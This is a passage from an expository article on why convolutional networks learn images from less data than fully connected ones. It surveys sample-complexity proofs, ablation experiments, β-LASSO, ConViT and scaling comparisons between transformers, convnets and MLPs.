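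The proof depends on finding a way to scramble the pixels that leaves every training example unchanged but turns the test example into one of the opposite class. If one exists, no method with this symmetry can classify both the original and scrambled test examples correctly. With few training examples, one usually does exist, because most pixels are never lit in those examples. The gap of order d is much smaller than d², so part of the disadvantage of fully connected networks in these proofs depends on the training algorithm.

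The group also tried the energy task on real photographs. They labelled 32 × 32 colour images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by whether the red channel had more energy than the green one. The theorem does not cover photographs, which are far from Gaussian, but convolutional networks with 10 channels per layer still consistently beat fully connected ones with up to 10,000 units per layer, as they did on Gaussian inputs. Because the labels were still artificial, the test provides little evidence about recognising objects.

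### Locality and weight sharing separately

Li, Zhang and Arora compared only fully connected and convolutional networks. Adding a locally connected network to the comparison makes it possible to determine separately how much locality and weight sharing reduce the data needed.

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, compare how many examples three kinds of network need to learn the same function of 4d Gaussian numbers. In each half of the input, the function subtracts the sum of the squares at the even positions from the sum of the squares at the odd positions. It then multiplies the two differences. A convolutional network needs on the order of log² d examples, ignoring smaller factors, while a locally connected network needs on the order of d and a fully connected network on the order of d².

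The lower bounds again come from the size of a symmetry. In the locally connected network, each first-layer unit sees two neighbouring inputs. Its two starting weights have the same distribution, so training would go equally well if the two inputs of any pair were swapped. There are 2d pairs, and the network needs of order d examples to learn the order of the inputs in each one. A convolutional network uses the same filter on every pair, so it learns this only once. For a fully connected network, the symmetry includes all rotations of the input, and the number of quantities needed to specify a rotation grows as d². The bound for locally connected networks holds for both Adam and ordinary gradient descent, but the bound for fully connected networks does not extend to Adam.

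Unlike the two-layer networks of 2020, these networks are deep. Their depth grows with the logarithm of the input size d, and each layer halves the length of the signal while adding channels. This design also weakens the common objection that convolution's locality prevents a network from connecting distant parts of the input. Wang and Wu proved that such a network can learn a function of a few far-apart inputs from on the order of log² d examples. In their experiment, with 4,096 inputs and only 400 examples, a convolutional network learned functions of both nearby and distant inputs, while a small fully connected network fitted the training examples but failed on new ones.

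One weakness is that the upper bounds assume a procedure that finds the best-fitting network, subject to a penalty on large weights, without showing that gradient descent would find it. Another is that the task looks nothing like vision. In a photograph, something small and meaningful appears somewhere in an irrelevant background.

### A signal hidden in one of many patches

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) defines a task with that feature. Each input has k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random for each example, contains a fixed pattern, the signal, multiplied by 1 or −1. Gaussian noise is added to every patch, including the one with the signal. The label is the sign of the signal, whichever patch contains it. The learner doesn't know the pattern beforehand.

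All three networks have one hidden layer of k units, and each unit outputs zero unless its response exceeds a trainable threshold, which helps it ignore patches of pure noise. Each unit has kd weights in the fully connected network and d weights, covering a single patch, in the locally connected one. In the convolutional network, all the units share the same d weights.

A fully connected network needs at least of order k²d examples. The proof splits the task into k smaller ones, one for each patch that can hold the signal, so each gets about m/k of the m examples. For each smaller task, the network has to find the signal's direction in the whole input space of kd dimensions, because the rotation symmetry rules out any prior knowledge that the signal occupies a single patch. Knowing the direction for one patch hardly helps with the others. Estimating a direction in kd dimensions takes of order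 kd noisy examples, so m/k must be at least of order kd, which gives the k²d bound.

In the locally connected network, each unit takes input from only one patch, so each smaller task has d dimensions instead of kd. The network still has to learn the same pattern separately in every patch, so it needs at least on the order of kd examples. (The paper's short statement of this theorem has k²d, which is a slip; the proof and the abstract give kd.) A convolutional network learns the pattern once, from all the examples together, and needs at most on the order of k + d. Locality thus removes the need for examples to find the patches, and weight sharing removes the need for more examples to relearn the pattern at each position.

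A 24 × 24 pixel colour picture, cut into 64 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, has k = 64 and d = 27. The figures below leave out constants, the noise level and logarithms.

| Network | Weights in the hidden layer | Examples needed | For k = 64, d = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least k²d | 110,592 or more |
| Locally connected | kd | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 1,728 to 5,824 |
| Convolutional | d | at most k + d | 91 or fewer |

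The fully connected network needs over a thousand times as many examples as the convolutional one. Locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 19 in this example, but their exact shares are less certain because the upper and lower bounds for the locally connected network differ by a factor of more than three. The upper bounds come from a version of gradient descent, so they describe networks that a computer could train. Lahoti and colleagues expected d rather than k + d for the convolutional network, and suspect that the extra k comes from their analysis or is unavoidable when training efficiently.

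The lower bounds equal the number of hidden-layer weights in each network, which recalls LeCun's 1989 rule that a network should have as few free weights as possible. But the bounds come from the number of unknown values that a learner with a given symmetry has to estimate from noisy examples, not from a count of weights.

The formulas also suggest that convolution should matter little when the signal always appears in the same place, because k is then 1 and all three bounds are close to d. This roughly describes Martin and Pittman's study of cropped bank-cheque digits, where convolution made little difference. The match is loose because real characters contain smaller strokes that do move around. Still, the result is consistent with the theory's prediction that a built-in assumption about position reduces the data needed more when the important pattern moves more freely.

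### A cost that more data does not remove

All these bounds count examples, so enough examples could satisfy them. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) describes a case in which the obstacle is computation. The input is a row of n values, each 1 or −1, and the label depends only on k consecutive values at a fixed but unknown position. When k is about the logarithm of n, gradient descent can train a convolutional network on this task with a number of units and steps that grows roughly as the cube of n.

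To show that fully connected networks struggle, the two researchers choose the label to be the product of the k values, known as their parity. Parity is hard for gradient descent because flipping any one value flips the label, so a partly correct guess about which values matter brings no improvement. The starting weights treat all input positions alike, so finding 6 consecutive values among 64 is as hard as finding any 6 of them, and there are 74,974,368 possible choices. The parities of different choices are uncorrelated, so a randomly initialised unit can correlate noticeably with very few of them. On average, the initial gradient for the right choice is close to zero, and training hardly moves. Avoiding this requires a network whose size grows faster than any fixed power of n.

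This result assumes the exact gradient over all possible inputs, so more training examples would not help. It is less complete than the bounds on examples because it concerns only the gradient at the start of training. Lahoti and colleagues also object that it shows only that the gradient is too small for a machine of finite precision, and is not a proper lower bound. Convolution does not remove computational difficulty in general, either. Kiani and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient-like methods need enormous resources to learn some functions that convolutional networks compute.

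The positive result does not depend on weight sharing. It also holds for locally connected networks, because the values that determine the label are always in the same place. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz confirmed this with rows of handwritten digits, where the label was the parity of the three middle digits. Convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length, and the locally connected ones did better. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew and did no better than chance at 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network was much better on short rows, and all three failed on long ones.

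Searching for a better architecture would not get around this. If the order of the values is unknown, the learner must find an arbitrary small set of relevant inputs, and no fast algorithm is known for doing so. A convolutional network avoids this problem only because its designer already knows which inputs are neighbours.

### Where the assumptions fail

In most of these tasks, the inputs are independent random numbers, so they contain no clue about which ones belong together. Photographs do, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A fully connected network starts with no preference for the pixel grid, but it can learn part of the grid from the pictures. The proofs exclude this source of information, so their formulas probably overstate the disadvantage of fully connected networks on natural images.

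*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) shows that similar neighbours can also reduce the benefit of weight sharing. Mori and Weber trained convolutional and locally connected networks to imitate a small convolutional network, with inputs at P positions. When the positions are independent, the two networks follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional one learns exactly P times as fast because each example provides P corrections for the shared filter and only one for each separate filter.

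When the positions are correlated, those P corrections partly repeat one another, and a shared filter's errors add up across positions instead of cancelling. If both networks train on noisy labels with the same small learning rate, the convolutional network ends up with the larger error. For six positions with a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formulas give it about 3.2 times the error of the locally connected network. When each network uses the best learning rate for the length of its training, the locally connected network does better in short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional network does better in long runs. The calculations assume that all positions are equally correlated, whereas in photographs the correlation fades with distance.

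Mori and Weber also measured the benefit of locality on its own. With D features at each position, a convolutional network needs on the order of D examples if its filter is the right size and D log D if its filter is too wide. The pattern can fit in several equally good places within a filter that is too wide. Training first settles on a compromise between them, and small random differences in the starting weights take time to push it towards one. The extra factor of log D is much smaller than the factor of k in the hidden-signal task. But the network with the wide filter is still convolutional, and only has to find the pattern's position within the filter. Other theoretical work, on simpler learners, has found that locality changes how fast error falls with more data, while translation invariance does not.

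Data augmentation breaks the symmetry that the lower bounds depend on. Adding shifted copies of every picture uses the pixel grid, because shifting a rotated picture gives a different result from rotating a shifted one. Training with these copies no longer treats all rotated versions of a task alike, so the d² bound does not apply.

Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, calculated how much augmentation reduces data needs. Their target function sums the responses to one hidden pattern at r shifted positions. They compared a network with shared weights, a network without them, and the same unshared network trained on all r shifted copies of every example. They counted training as successful if at least one unit aligned with the pattern, or one of its shifted copies, by some fixed amount. In the simplest, quadratic case, a unit had to align instead with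 the space that the shifted copies span.

In the quadratic case, with inputs of d numbers, weight sharing and full augmentation both need on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and training with neither needs on the order of rd. All three need more examples for more complicated functions, but the ratio is still r. The examples already come from a symmetric distribution, so averaging over the shifted copies does not change the average direction of training. It reduces the random noise in each step, which allows steps r times as large. Full augmentation takes more computation, because every step has to process r copies of each example. Dan Cireşan's group made a similar trade of computation for examples in its 2010 record on MNIST. The theorem covers shifts that wrap around the edge of the input, and shifting pictures by a few random pixels gives only part of the effect.

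Pretraining breaks the symmetry too. The rotation argument holds only if the starting weights are equally likely to point in every direction, and pretrained weights are not. Weights pretrained on photographs already contain information about which pixels belong together. None of the bounds covers the number of examples a pretrained network needs for its next task.

These ways around the proofs exist wherever the symmetry argument is used. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) applies the argument to the Möbius function, which depends on a whole number's prime factors and seems to behave randomly. Fully connected networks of any depth and width, trained with a noisy form of gradient descent for a reasonable number of steps, almost certainly fail to do noticeably better than always answering zero, whether they receive the number's digits or its remainders after division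 by many primes.

According to the paper, a successful learner would have to represent the numbers differently, break the symmetry, or use a method the proofs don't cover. Pozdnyakov considers all three easy, for example with a transformer that learns its own representation of the digits, but still expects such a learner to fail because the function probably has no usable pattern. Pictures do have usable patterns, so breaking the symmetry can help with them.

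## Experiments that remove convolution or try to learn it

By the mid-2010s, researchers could train large fully connected networks on small photographs, which let them change only the network's built-in structure while keeping the pictures the same. Most used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, with the same number in a hundred classes.

If a fully connected network does worse on these pictures, it may be too small to represent a good solution, it may have too few training pictures to tell a good solution from a bad one, or training may fail to find a good solution that exists. The experiments help distinguish these causes.

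### Removing weight sharing, then locality

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, took two convolutional networks and removed weight sharing, then locality. The shallow network has one convolutional layer with 9 × 9 filters, and the deep one has eight convolutional layers; both end in two fully connected layers. Neither uses pooling, which would have made the effect of convolution harder to isolate. The fully connected version of each has about 256 million weights. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training pictures).

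| Network | Shallow, CIFAR-10 | Shallow, CIFAR-100 | Deep, CIFAR-10 | Deep, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.05 | 62.51 | 89.79 | 62.26 |
| Locally connected | 85.86 | 62.03 | 86.07 | 55.71 |
| Fully connected | 78.63 | 51.43 | 63.62 | 35.51 |

Removing locality reduced accuracy much more than removing weight sharing. On CIFAR-10, the shallow network lost 1.2 points without weight sharing and another 7.2 without locality either. The deep network lost 3.7 points and then about 22 more.

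LeCun's 1989 experiment with 480 digit pictures gave the opposite ranking, with weight sharing removing most of the errors. The number of pictures probably explains much of the difference, because a network can learn separate filters for each position far more easily from 50,000 training pictures than from 320. The way LeCun made the digit pictures also favoured weight sharing. Neyshabur's shallow network was a mild test of weight sharing, because only its first layer had any to remove.

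### Shuffling the pixels

A locally connected network might do better than a fully connected one only because it has fewer connections and so less room to memorise. The shuffled-pixel test checks whether the spatial order of the pixels matters. The experimenter applies the same random rearrangement of pixel positions to every training and test picture, then retrains the network from random weights.

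The shuffled pictures look like noise to a person, but the shuffling makes no difference to a fully connected network. A convolutional network loses accuracy because it now applies its small filters to pixels from unrelated parts of the picture. The online tutorial *What a Convolution Assumes* explains that the size of this loss, compared with the fully connected network's, measures how much the spatial prior was contributing. The gap was modest in the tutorial's example because the digit pictures had already been pooled, which did much of the spatial processing.

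The drop in accuracy after shuffling the pixels may overstate how much the convolutional prior helps, because a false assumption can be worse than none. Data augmentation can also affect the result, since if the experimenter shifts the images before shuffling their pixels, the training data still contain information about the original grid, and even a fully connected network can benefit from it.

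Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, avoided the first problem by comparing two networks with equally many connections. The networks classified spoken digits, which a model of the inner ear had turned into signals on 700 channels ordered by frequency. Each unit took input from 74 neighbouring channels in one network and from about as many randomly chosen channels in the other. The network with neighbouring channels was more accurate at every size tested. This advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the channels, so it came from that order.

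The windows also had to suit the task to help. In recordings of hand gestures, units that each received one direction of motion beat units with random inputs, while units that each received one patch of the picture did not. The reverse was true for recordings of still photographs that the experimenters had moved in front of the camera. The advantage shrank as the researchers made each unit more complex, and on the spoken digits it disappeared. These networks had no weight sharing, so the experiment tests only locality.

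### Copying a convolutional teacher

Better training signals might make up for a missing prior. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* by distillation, training student networks to imitate a teacher. The teacher averaged 16 convolutional networks and classified 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For each training picture, the students learned to reproduce the teacher's ten scores, one per class. These scores contain more information than a label because they also show which other classes the picture resembles. The students trained on 160 randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions of the training set, and an automatic search tuned their layer sizes and training settings.

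The best student without convolution had two hidden layers and 31.6 million weights, and it got 74.3% right. Adding more hidden layers lowered its accuracy. With the same number of weights, a student with one convolutional layer got 87.7% right, and a student with four got 92.6%. Even a student with one convolutional layer and a million weights got 84.5%.

The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes, they do." But the experiment also limited the size of the student networks. The first layer of the best single teacher network has 76 filters. A fully connected copy of that layer alone would need more than 200 million weights, several times as many as the largest student has in total. So the result shows that richer labels and augmentation are not enough at that size, but it doesn't show whether a larger fully connected network would have found the solution.

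### Starting from a convolutional solution

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, removed the size limit. They trained a convolutional network for a while, converted it into an equivalent fully connected network, and continued training without the constraints.

The conversion is exact, so both networks give the same answers at first. In their example, a 3 × 3 filter slides over a 4 × 4 picture and produces four outputs, so the equivalent fully connected layer has a table of 4 rows and 16 columns. The first row holds the nine filter values in the columns for the pixels that the filter covers at the top left (1 to 3, 5 to 7 and 9 to 11) and zeros elsewhere. The next three rows hold the same nine values, moved to the right by one, four and five columns. The filter fills 36 of the 64 entries with only nine different values. After the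 conversion, training can change every entry separately.

The convolutional network had three convolutional layers and reached about 72% on CIFAR-10 after 150 epochs, without data augmentation. The researchers saved copies of it at intervals from the start of training to the end, converted each one into a fully connected network, and trained it for another 100 epochs. A fully connected network of the same shape, with ordinary random starting weights, reached 57.5% at best.

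Converting the network before any training gave about 62.5% accuracy, so a random start with the right pattern of zeros and repeated values added about five points. Converting it after about 20 epochs worked best and gave higher accuracy than the fully trained convolutional network. Converting it at the end of training made little difference, because the network already fitted its training pictures and its weights hardly changed afterward.

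None of the converted networks fell back to the performance of an ordinary fully connected network. The magnitude of the weights outside the original filter windows never exceeded 8% of the magnitude of all the weights, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The filters hardly changed, so weight sharing mostly survived. In the networks converted after some training, the new weights formed faint silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the local filters.

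A fully connected network can therefore represent a solution as good as the convolutional one, and gradient descent stays close to that solution if it starts there. If it starts from ordinary random weights, it reaches a different solution. The second stage of training used a learning rate ten times lower than the first, and it is unclear what rate would make the comparison fair. But the pattern was the same with the Adam optimizer, and with AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

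A fully connected network may need much less than a copy of a convolutional network as its starting point. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks on ImageNet with a second goal besides learning the labels. Each layer had to produce similar representations for pictures that a layer of a convolutional guide network represented similarly. The guide could have random weights, in which case it could pass on the bias of its architecture but no knowledge of objects.

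A fully connected network with three wide layers improved from 34.1% to 39.5% top-5 accuracy (100% minus the top-5 error) with an untrained guide and to 43.0% with a trained one. A 50-layer fully connected network improved from 1.7% to 13.1% with an untrained guide, but only to 7.5% with a trained one. When the researchers removed the guide after 150 training steps, the 50-layer network still did not overfit, which suggests that suitable starting weights exist for such networks. The trained guide itself scored 89.2%, so the method prevented immediate overfitting but did not make the fully connected networks good image classifiers.

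### Learning local connections with β-LASSO

Both of these methods take their prior from a convolutional network. Neyshabur tried a much more general prior, a preference for few connections. He proved a bound on the gap between a network's error on its training pictures and its error on new ones. The bound depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights, and only logarithmically on the total number of weights. In principle, a huge fully connected network can therefore generalise well if training sets most of its weights to zero.

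His algorithm, β-LASSO, repeats two operations. The first takes an ordinary gradient step and also moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, proportional to a penalty strength λ. The second sets to zero every weight smaller in size than a threshold, βλ. The first operation alone is close to LASSO, a standard statistical method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The threshold makes it more aggressive, because a weight at zero comes back only if a single step moves it by at least βλ. The penalty does not encode which pixels are neighbours, but it favours solutions that use few pixels per unit, which breaks the rotation symmetry behind the lower bounds on data needs.

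The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly. All rows except the first use the shallow design.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, hidden layers of equal width, ordinary training | 75.12 | 50.75 |
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.63 | 51.43 |
| Fully connected, penalty without extra threshold (β = 0) | 82.45 | 55.58 |
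| Fully connected, β-LASSO (β = 50) | 85.19 | 59.56 |
| Locally connected, ordinary training | 85.86 | 62.03 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 87.05 | 62.51 |

β-LASSO closed about three quarters of the gap between the fully connected and convolutional networks on both sets of pictures. On a third set, photographs of house numbers, it slightly beat the convolutional network, by 94.07% to 93.38%.

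The first layer shows how it did this. After ordinary training, each unit still used the whole picture, though nearby weights had similar values. After β-LASSO, each unit used pixels from one small region, and the layer had fewer nonzero weights than the locally connected network. The pixels a unit used were scattered within its region instead of forming a solid block. Neyshabur's explanation is that adjacent pixels contain almost the same information, so spreading out lets a unit cover more of the picture with the same number of weights. Shuffling all the pixels does not change the algorithm's accuracy, so it must find the neighbourhoods from the pictures themselves.

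The method needed 256 million weights to roughly match what convolutional networks achieved in 2013, while Neyshabur's deep convolutional network did better with 1.45 million. The designer also supplied some knowledge by copying the network's very wide first layer from the shallow convolutional network. The first two rows of the table show that this width added 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training. β-LASSO learns only locality. Neyshabur left weight sharing for later work, because his theorem suggests that pushing weights towards equal values helps only if the pattern of sharing is simple to describe.

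A preference for few connections may not always recover as much. On the spoken digits, Adorante and colleagues found that a similar penalty improved a fully connected network, but it still performed worse than the one with built-in windows. The units came to favour particular frequency bands, but the bands stayed broad and overlapped.

### When the data alone produce local filters

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that a fully connected network can learn local filters without a penalty or starting from a convolutional network. They generated artificial 28 × 28 pixel images from smooth random patterns, in which nearby pixels were correlated, and increased the contrast until the patterns had sharp edges. The two classes of images differed in how far the correlation between pixels extended. A network with 100 hidden units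 learned to tell them apart with more than 98% accuracy.

About half of the units developed local filters, each with large weights in only one small region. The other units learned wave patterns that covered the whole picture. In further experiments, similar local filters appeared at positions spread over the whole picture, which is an approximate form of weight sharing. These filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

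The filters became local because the pictures had sharp edges. As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt generated blurry pictures from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the originals. The network learned this task nearly as well, but none of its filters became local. In a simplified model with a single unit, they split the training update into two parts. One depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels and leads to a wave-shaped filter. The other depends on relationships among four pixels that pairwise correlations can't explain. This second part makes the filter local, and it is zero for Gaussian pictures. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) builds on this and derives equations for the early learning of such a unit.

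The proofs that use Gaussian inputs leave out these statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt note that ordinary fully connected networks don't learn convolution from natural photographs, even though photographs have sharp edges. One reason may be that photograph datasets are too small. The network in their main experiment saw new pictures at every step. In a test with a fixed training set of 20 × 20 pictures, they used 100,000 pictures per pixel, or 40 million, for a task with only two classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

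### Softer priors in attention networks

Vision transformers have no built-in locality, so they are well suited to testing a prior that training can weaken. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) modified DeiT, a vision transformer tuned to learn from ImageNet alone. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel. In the first ten of ConViT's twelve layers, every head combines the usual attention, which compares the content of patches, with attention that depends only on their relative positions.

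At the start, each head's positional attention focuses on a different nearby patch, so nine heads together act like a 3 × 3 filter. Each head has a trainable number, called a gate, that sets the mix. The gate initially gives position 73% of the weight, and training can lower it without limit. Both networks trained on random fractions of ImageNet, with the number of epochs increased to keep the total number of pictures the same. The figures are the percentage of test pictures for which the network's first guess was right.

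| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8 | 47.8 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0 | 59.6 | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 73.7 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6 | 78.2 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9 | 81.4 | 1.5 |

This ConViT had 27 million weights and DeiT 22 million, but size does not explain the difference. With 48 million weights each and trained on a tenth of ImageNet, ConViT scored 59.7% and DeiT 47.8%. A version with position-based attention but neither the gates nor the convolutional start reached 54.6%. So more than half of the gain came from giving the layers an easy way to use position, and the rest from the gates and the convolutional start together.

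Training then relaxed the prior where it wasn't useful. In layers 6 to 10, the gates fell until the heads almost ignored position, while some heads in the first five layers kept using it. DeiT, which started without this prior, became more local in the first few epochs, and its lower layers stayed local. These results suggest that locality helps in early layers and that a transformer can learn some of it from ImageNet.

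*IBiT* (Giri, 2025) instead puts the prior into a mask that multiplies each entry of the attention table by a trainable number. At first, these numbers are largest for nearby patches and decrease smoothly with distance. A full mask would need one number for every pair of patches, so IBiT builds it from the product of two much smaller tables. With about 6 million weights, IBiT scored 74.2% on all of ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for ConViT and 72.2% for DeiT.

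Part of this gain comes from removing CutMix, an augmentation method that pastes parts of one picture into another. Giri removed it because it interfered with the masks. With CutMix, IBiT scored 72.2%, only 0.7 points above Giri's own run of DeiT. Giri reports no run of DeiT without CutMix, so it is unclear how much removing it would have helped an ordinary transformer. Giri also trained IBiT and DeiT on fractions of ImageNet and concluded that IBiT needs less data, but published those results only as curves.

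### Representation, data or search

The converted networks of 2019 show that a large enough fully connected network can represent the same function as a convolutional network. But representation is still an obstacle when the number of weights is fixed, as it was for the distilled students, because a fully connected copy of even a small convolutional network takes hundreds of times as many weights.

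Large fully connected networks can fit CIFAR-10's training images perfectly, so getting the training error down isn't the main obstacle either. But a huge number of weight settings fit those images, and most do badly on new ones. Nothing steers gradient descent from random weights toward a setting with local filters. A convolutional start, 150 steps with a guide, or a penalty on connections can do so, at least partly, which is why such different interventions all help.

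More pictures could also provide that reason, since each one rules out some of the settings that fit the others. In the parity task of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, by contrast, a fully connected network has almost no gradient to follow even with unlimited examples. On photographs, the missing prior mainly makes good settings hard to find, because data are limited. If so, the advantage of built-in structure should shrink as the number of pictures grows, and ConViT's lead over DeiT did shrink, from 13 points on 5% of ImageNet to 1.5 points on all of it.

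## Does the advantage of structure shrink or grow with scale?

A lead measured in points of accuracy, like ConViT's over DeiT, would shrink with more data in almost any comparison, because both networks' errors fall. A more useful question is how much extra data the less structured network needs to catch up, and whether that amount changes with scale.

### What it costs to replace a prior

In many experiments, a network's error falls along a curve close to

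error = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of training examples. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the error falls, and A sets the overall height of the curve. A prior can change either number.

Suppose a structured network and a plain one both have α = 0.25, but A is twice as large for the plain one. To halve its error, the plain network needs 2^(1/0.25) = 16 times as many examples. It therefore needs 16,000 examples to match the structured network's 1,000, and 16 billion to match its 1 billion. This factor is large but doesn't change with scale, so anyone with 16 times the data can do without the prior. Mori and Weber's result for independent positions is of this type, since their convolutional network learned exactly P times as fast at every stage.

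Suppose A is still twice as large for the plain network, but its exponent is 0.30 and the structured network's is 0.25. The two errors are equal when N^0.05 = 2, or N = 2^20, which is about a million examples. With a thousand examples, the plain network makes about 40% more errors than the structured one, and with a billion it makes about 30% fewer. Sutton predicts this pattern in his essay. But the crossover point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the plain network's exponent were 0.27, the curves would meet at 2^50 examples, about a million billion.

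The prior can also improve the exponent. If A is the same for both networks but the exponent is 0.30 for the structured network and 0.25 for the plain one, the plain network needs N^1.2 examples to match the structured network trained on N. That is 16 times as much data when N is a million and 63 times as much when N is a billion, so the data advantage of structure grows with scale.

Measured curves often flatten at a floor, the error that remains no matter how much data there is, for example because some test labels are wrong. Near the floor, the curves of networks with quite different exponents look alike. N can also stand for the number of weights or the amount of computation, and each has its own exponent.

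### Vision transformers overtake older convolutional networks

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, the attention network used for language, to photographs with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It uses the same weights to turn each patch's 768 numbers into a vector, then adds a trainable position code to each vector. Attention layers exchange information between patches, and between those layers a small fully connected network processes each patch separately, using the same weights for all of them.

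The position codes started with no information about which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar codes, and the codes reflected the rows and columns of the picture. Building the two-dimensional layout into the codes brought no significant gain.

To measure how much data could make up for the missing structure, the team trained networks on random subsets of JFT, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled photographs. It used the same settings for every subset so that the results would reflect the architectures rather than the tuning. A small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that needs slightly more computation, when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but did better when they were trained on 90 million. The same reversal occurred with a larger transformer and a larger convolutional network.

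On the full collection, transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computing as convolutional networks to reach the same performance. The best transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly after the equivalent of 2,500 days of training on one core of a Google AI chip, while a large ResNet reached 87.54% after 9,900. Networks that fed convolutional features into a transformer did slightly better than pure transformers at small computing budgets, but the difference disappeared at larger ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

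Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues at Facebook showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) that the transformer's need for data depended heavily on how it was trained. They trained the same architecture, with 86 million weights, only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, in about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. Their version, DeiT, scored 83.1%, against 77.9% for the original at the same image resolution. The new training recipe consisted mostly of stronger augmentation and regularization. Without the two methods that blend or paste together pairs of pictures, accuracy at the lower training resolution fell from 81.8% to 75.8%.

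DeiT could also learn from a teacher network, and a convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer even though the student had no convolutions. A transformer teacher that scored 81.8% produced a student that scored 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher that scored only 80.0% produced a student that scored 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the teacher's inductive bias. Students of a convolutional teacher disagreed with it on about 10% of pictures, compared with 13% for a transformer trained on labels alone. With longer training and higher resolution, the best student reached 85.2%, above the 84.15% of the original transformer of that size after pretraining on JFT. So the crossover somewhere between 9 and 90 million pictures depends on the training recipe and is not a fixed property of the two architectures.

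### Convolutional networks at the same computing budget

Another weakness of the 2020 comparison was that it used an older type of convolutional network. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer type, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled pictures. They used several network sizes and computing budgets that differed by a factor of more than 250. As the budget grew, the error on held-out pictures fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign that convolutional networks level off early. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet (fine-tuning) and compared them with published transformers.

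| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining, in thousands of TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280 |

The figures for transformers are estimates of how much computing their training would take on the same chip. NFNet suits that chip particularly well and others less well, so the amounts of computing match only approximately. The transformers also trained on 3 billion pictures, while NFNet trained on 4 billion. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that convolution becomes a handicap at large scale. Smith and colleagues see it as support for the bitter lesson, in the sense that data and computing matter more than the choice between sensible designs.

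It also changes how to interpret the 2020 finding that transformers needed only a half to a quarter of the computing that ResNets did. That advantage could have come from the transformer's weaker prior or from the age of the ResNet design, and a better convolutional network mostly removed it. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion at smaller scale with ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competed with transformers by combining design choices researchers had studied separately over the previous decade.

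All the networks in the table score about 90%. Their scores may be similar partly because ImageNet has labelling errors and pictures that show several objects, which limit how high any network can score. Vision transformers also share weights across patches, so the comparison is between two structured designs. A network with neither locality nor weight sharing is a harder test of what scale can do.

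### Fully connected networks with 12 million photographs

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann write in *Scaling MLPs* (2023) that nobody had yet published results for a plain fully connected network trained on ImageNet. They built networks with up to 124 million weights and shrank all pictures to 64 × 64 pixels to keep the first layer manageable. Apart from fully connected layers, the networks had only general-purpose training aids, such as shortcuts that let a signal skip a layer.

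They pretrained the largest network for 800 passes through about 12 million labelled pictures from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned it on each test collection. The table compares it with a smaller fully connected network and with ResNet-18, a convolutional network of about 12 million weights, both trained from scratch on each collection. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

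| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, from scratch, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, from scratch, with augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pretrained with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
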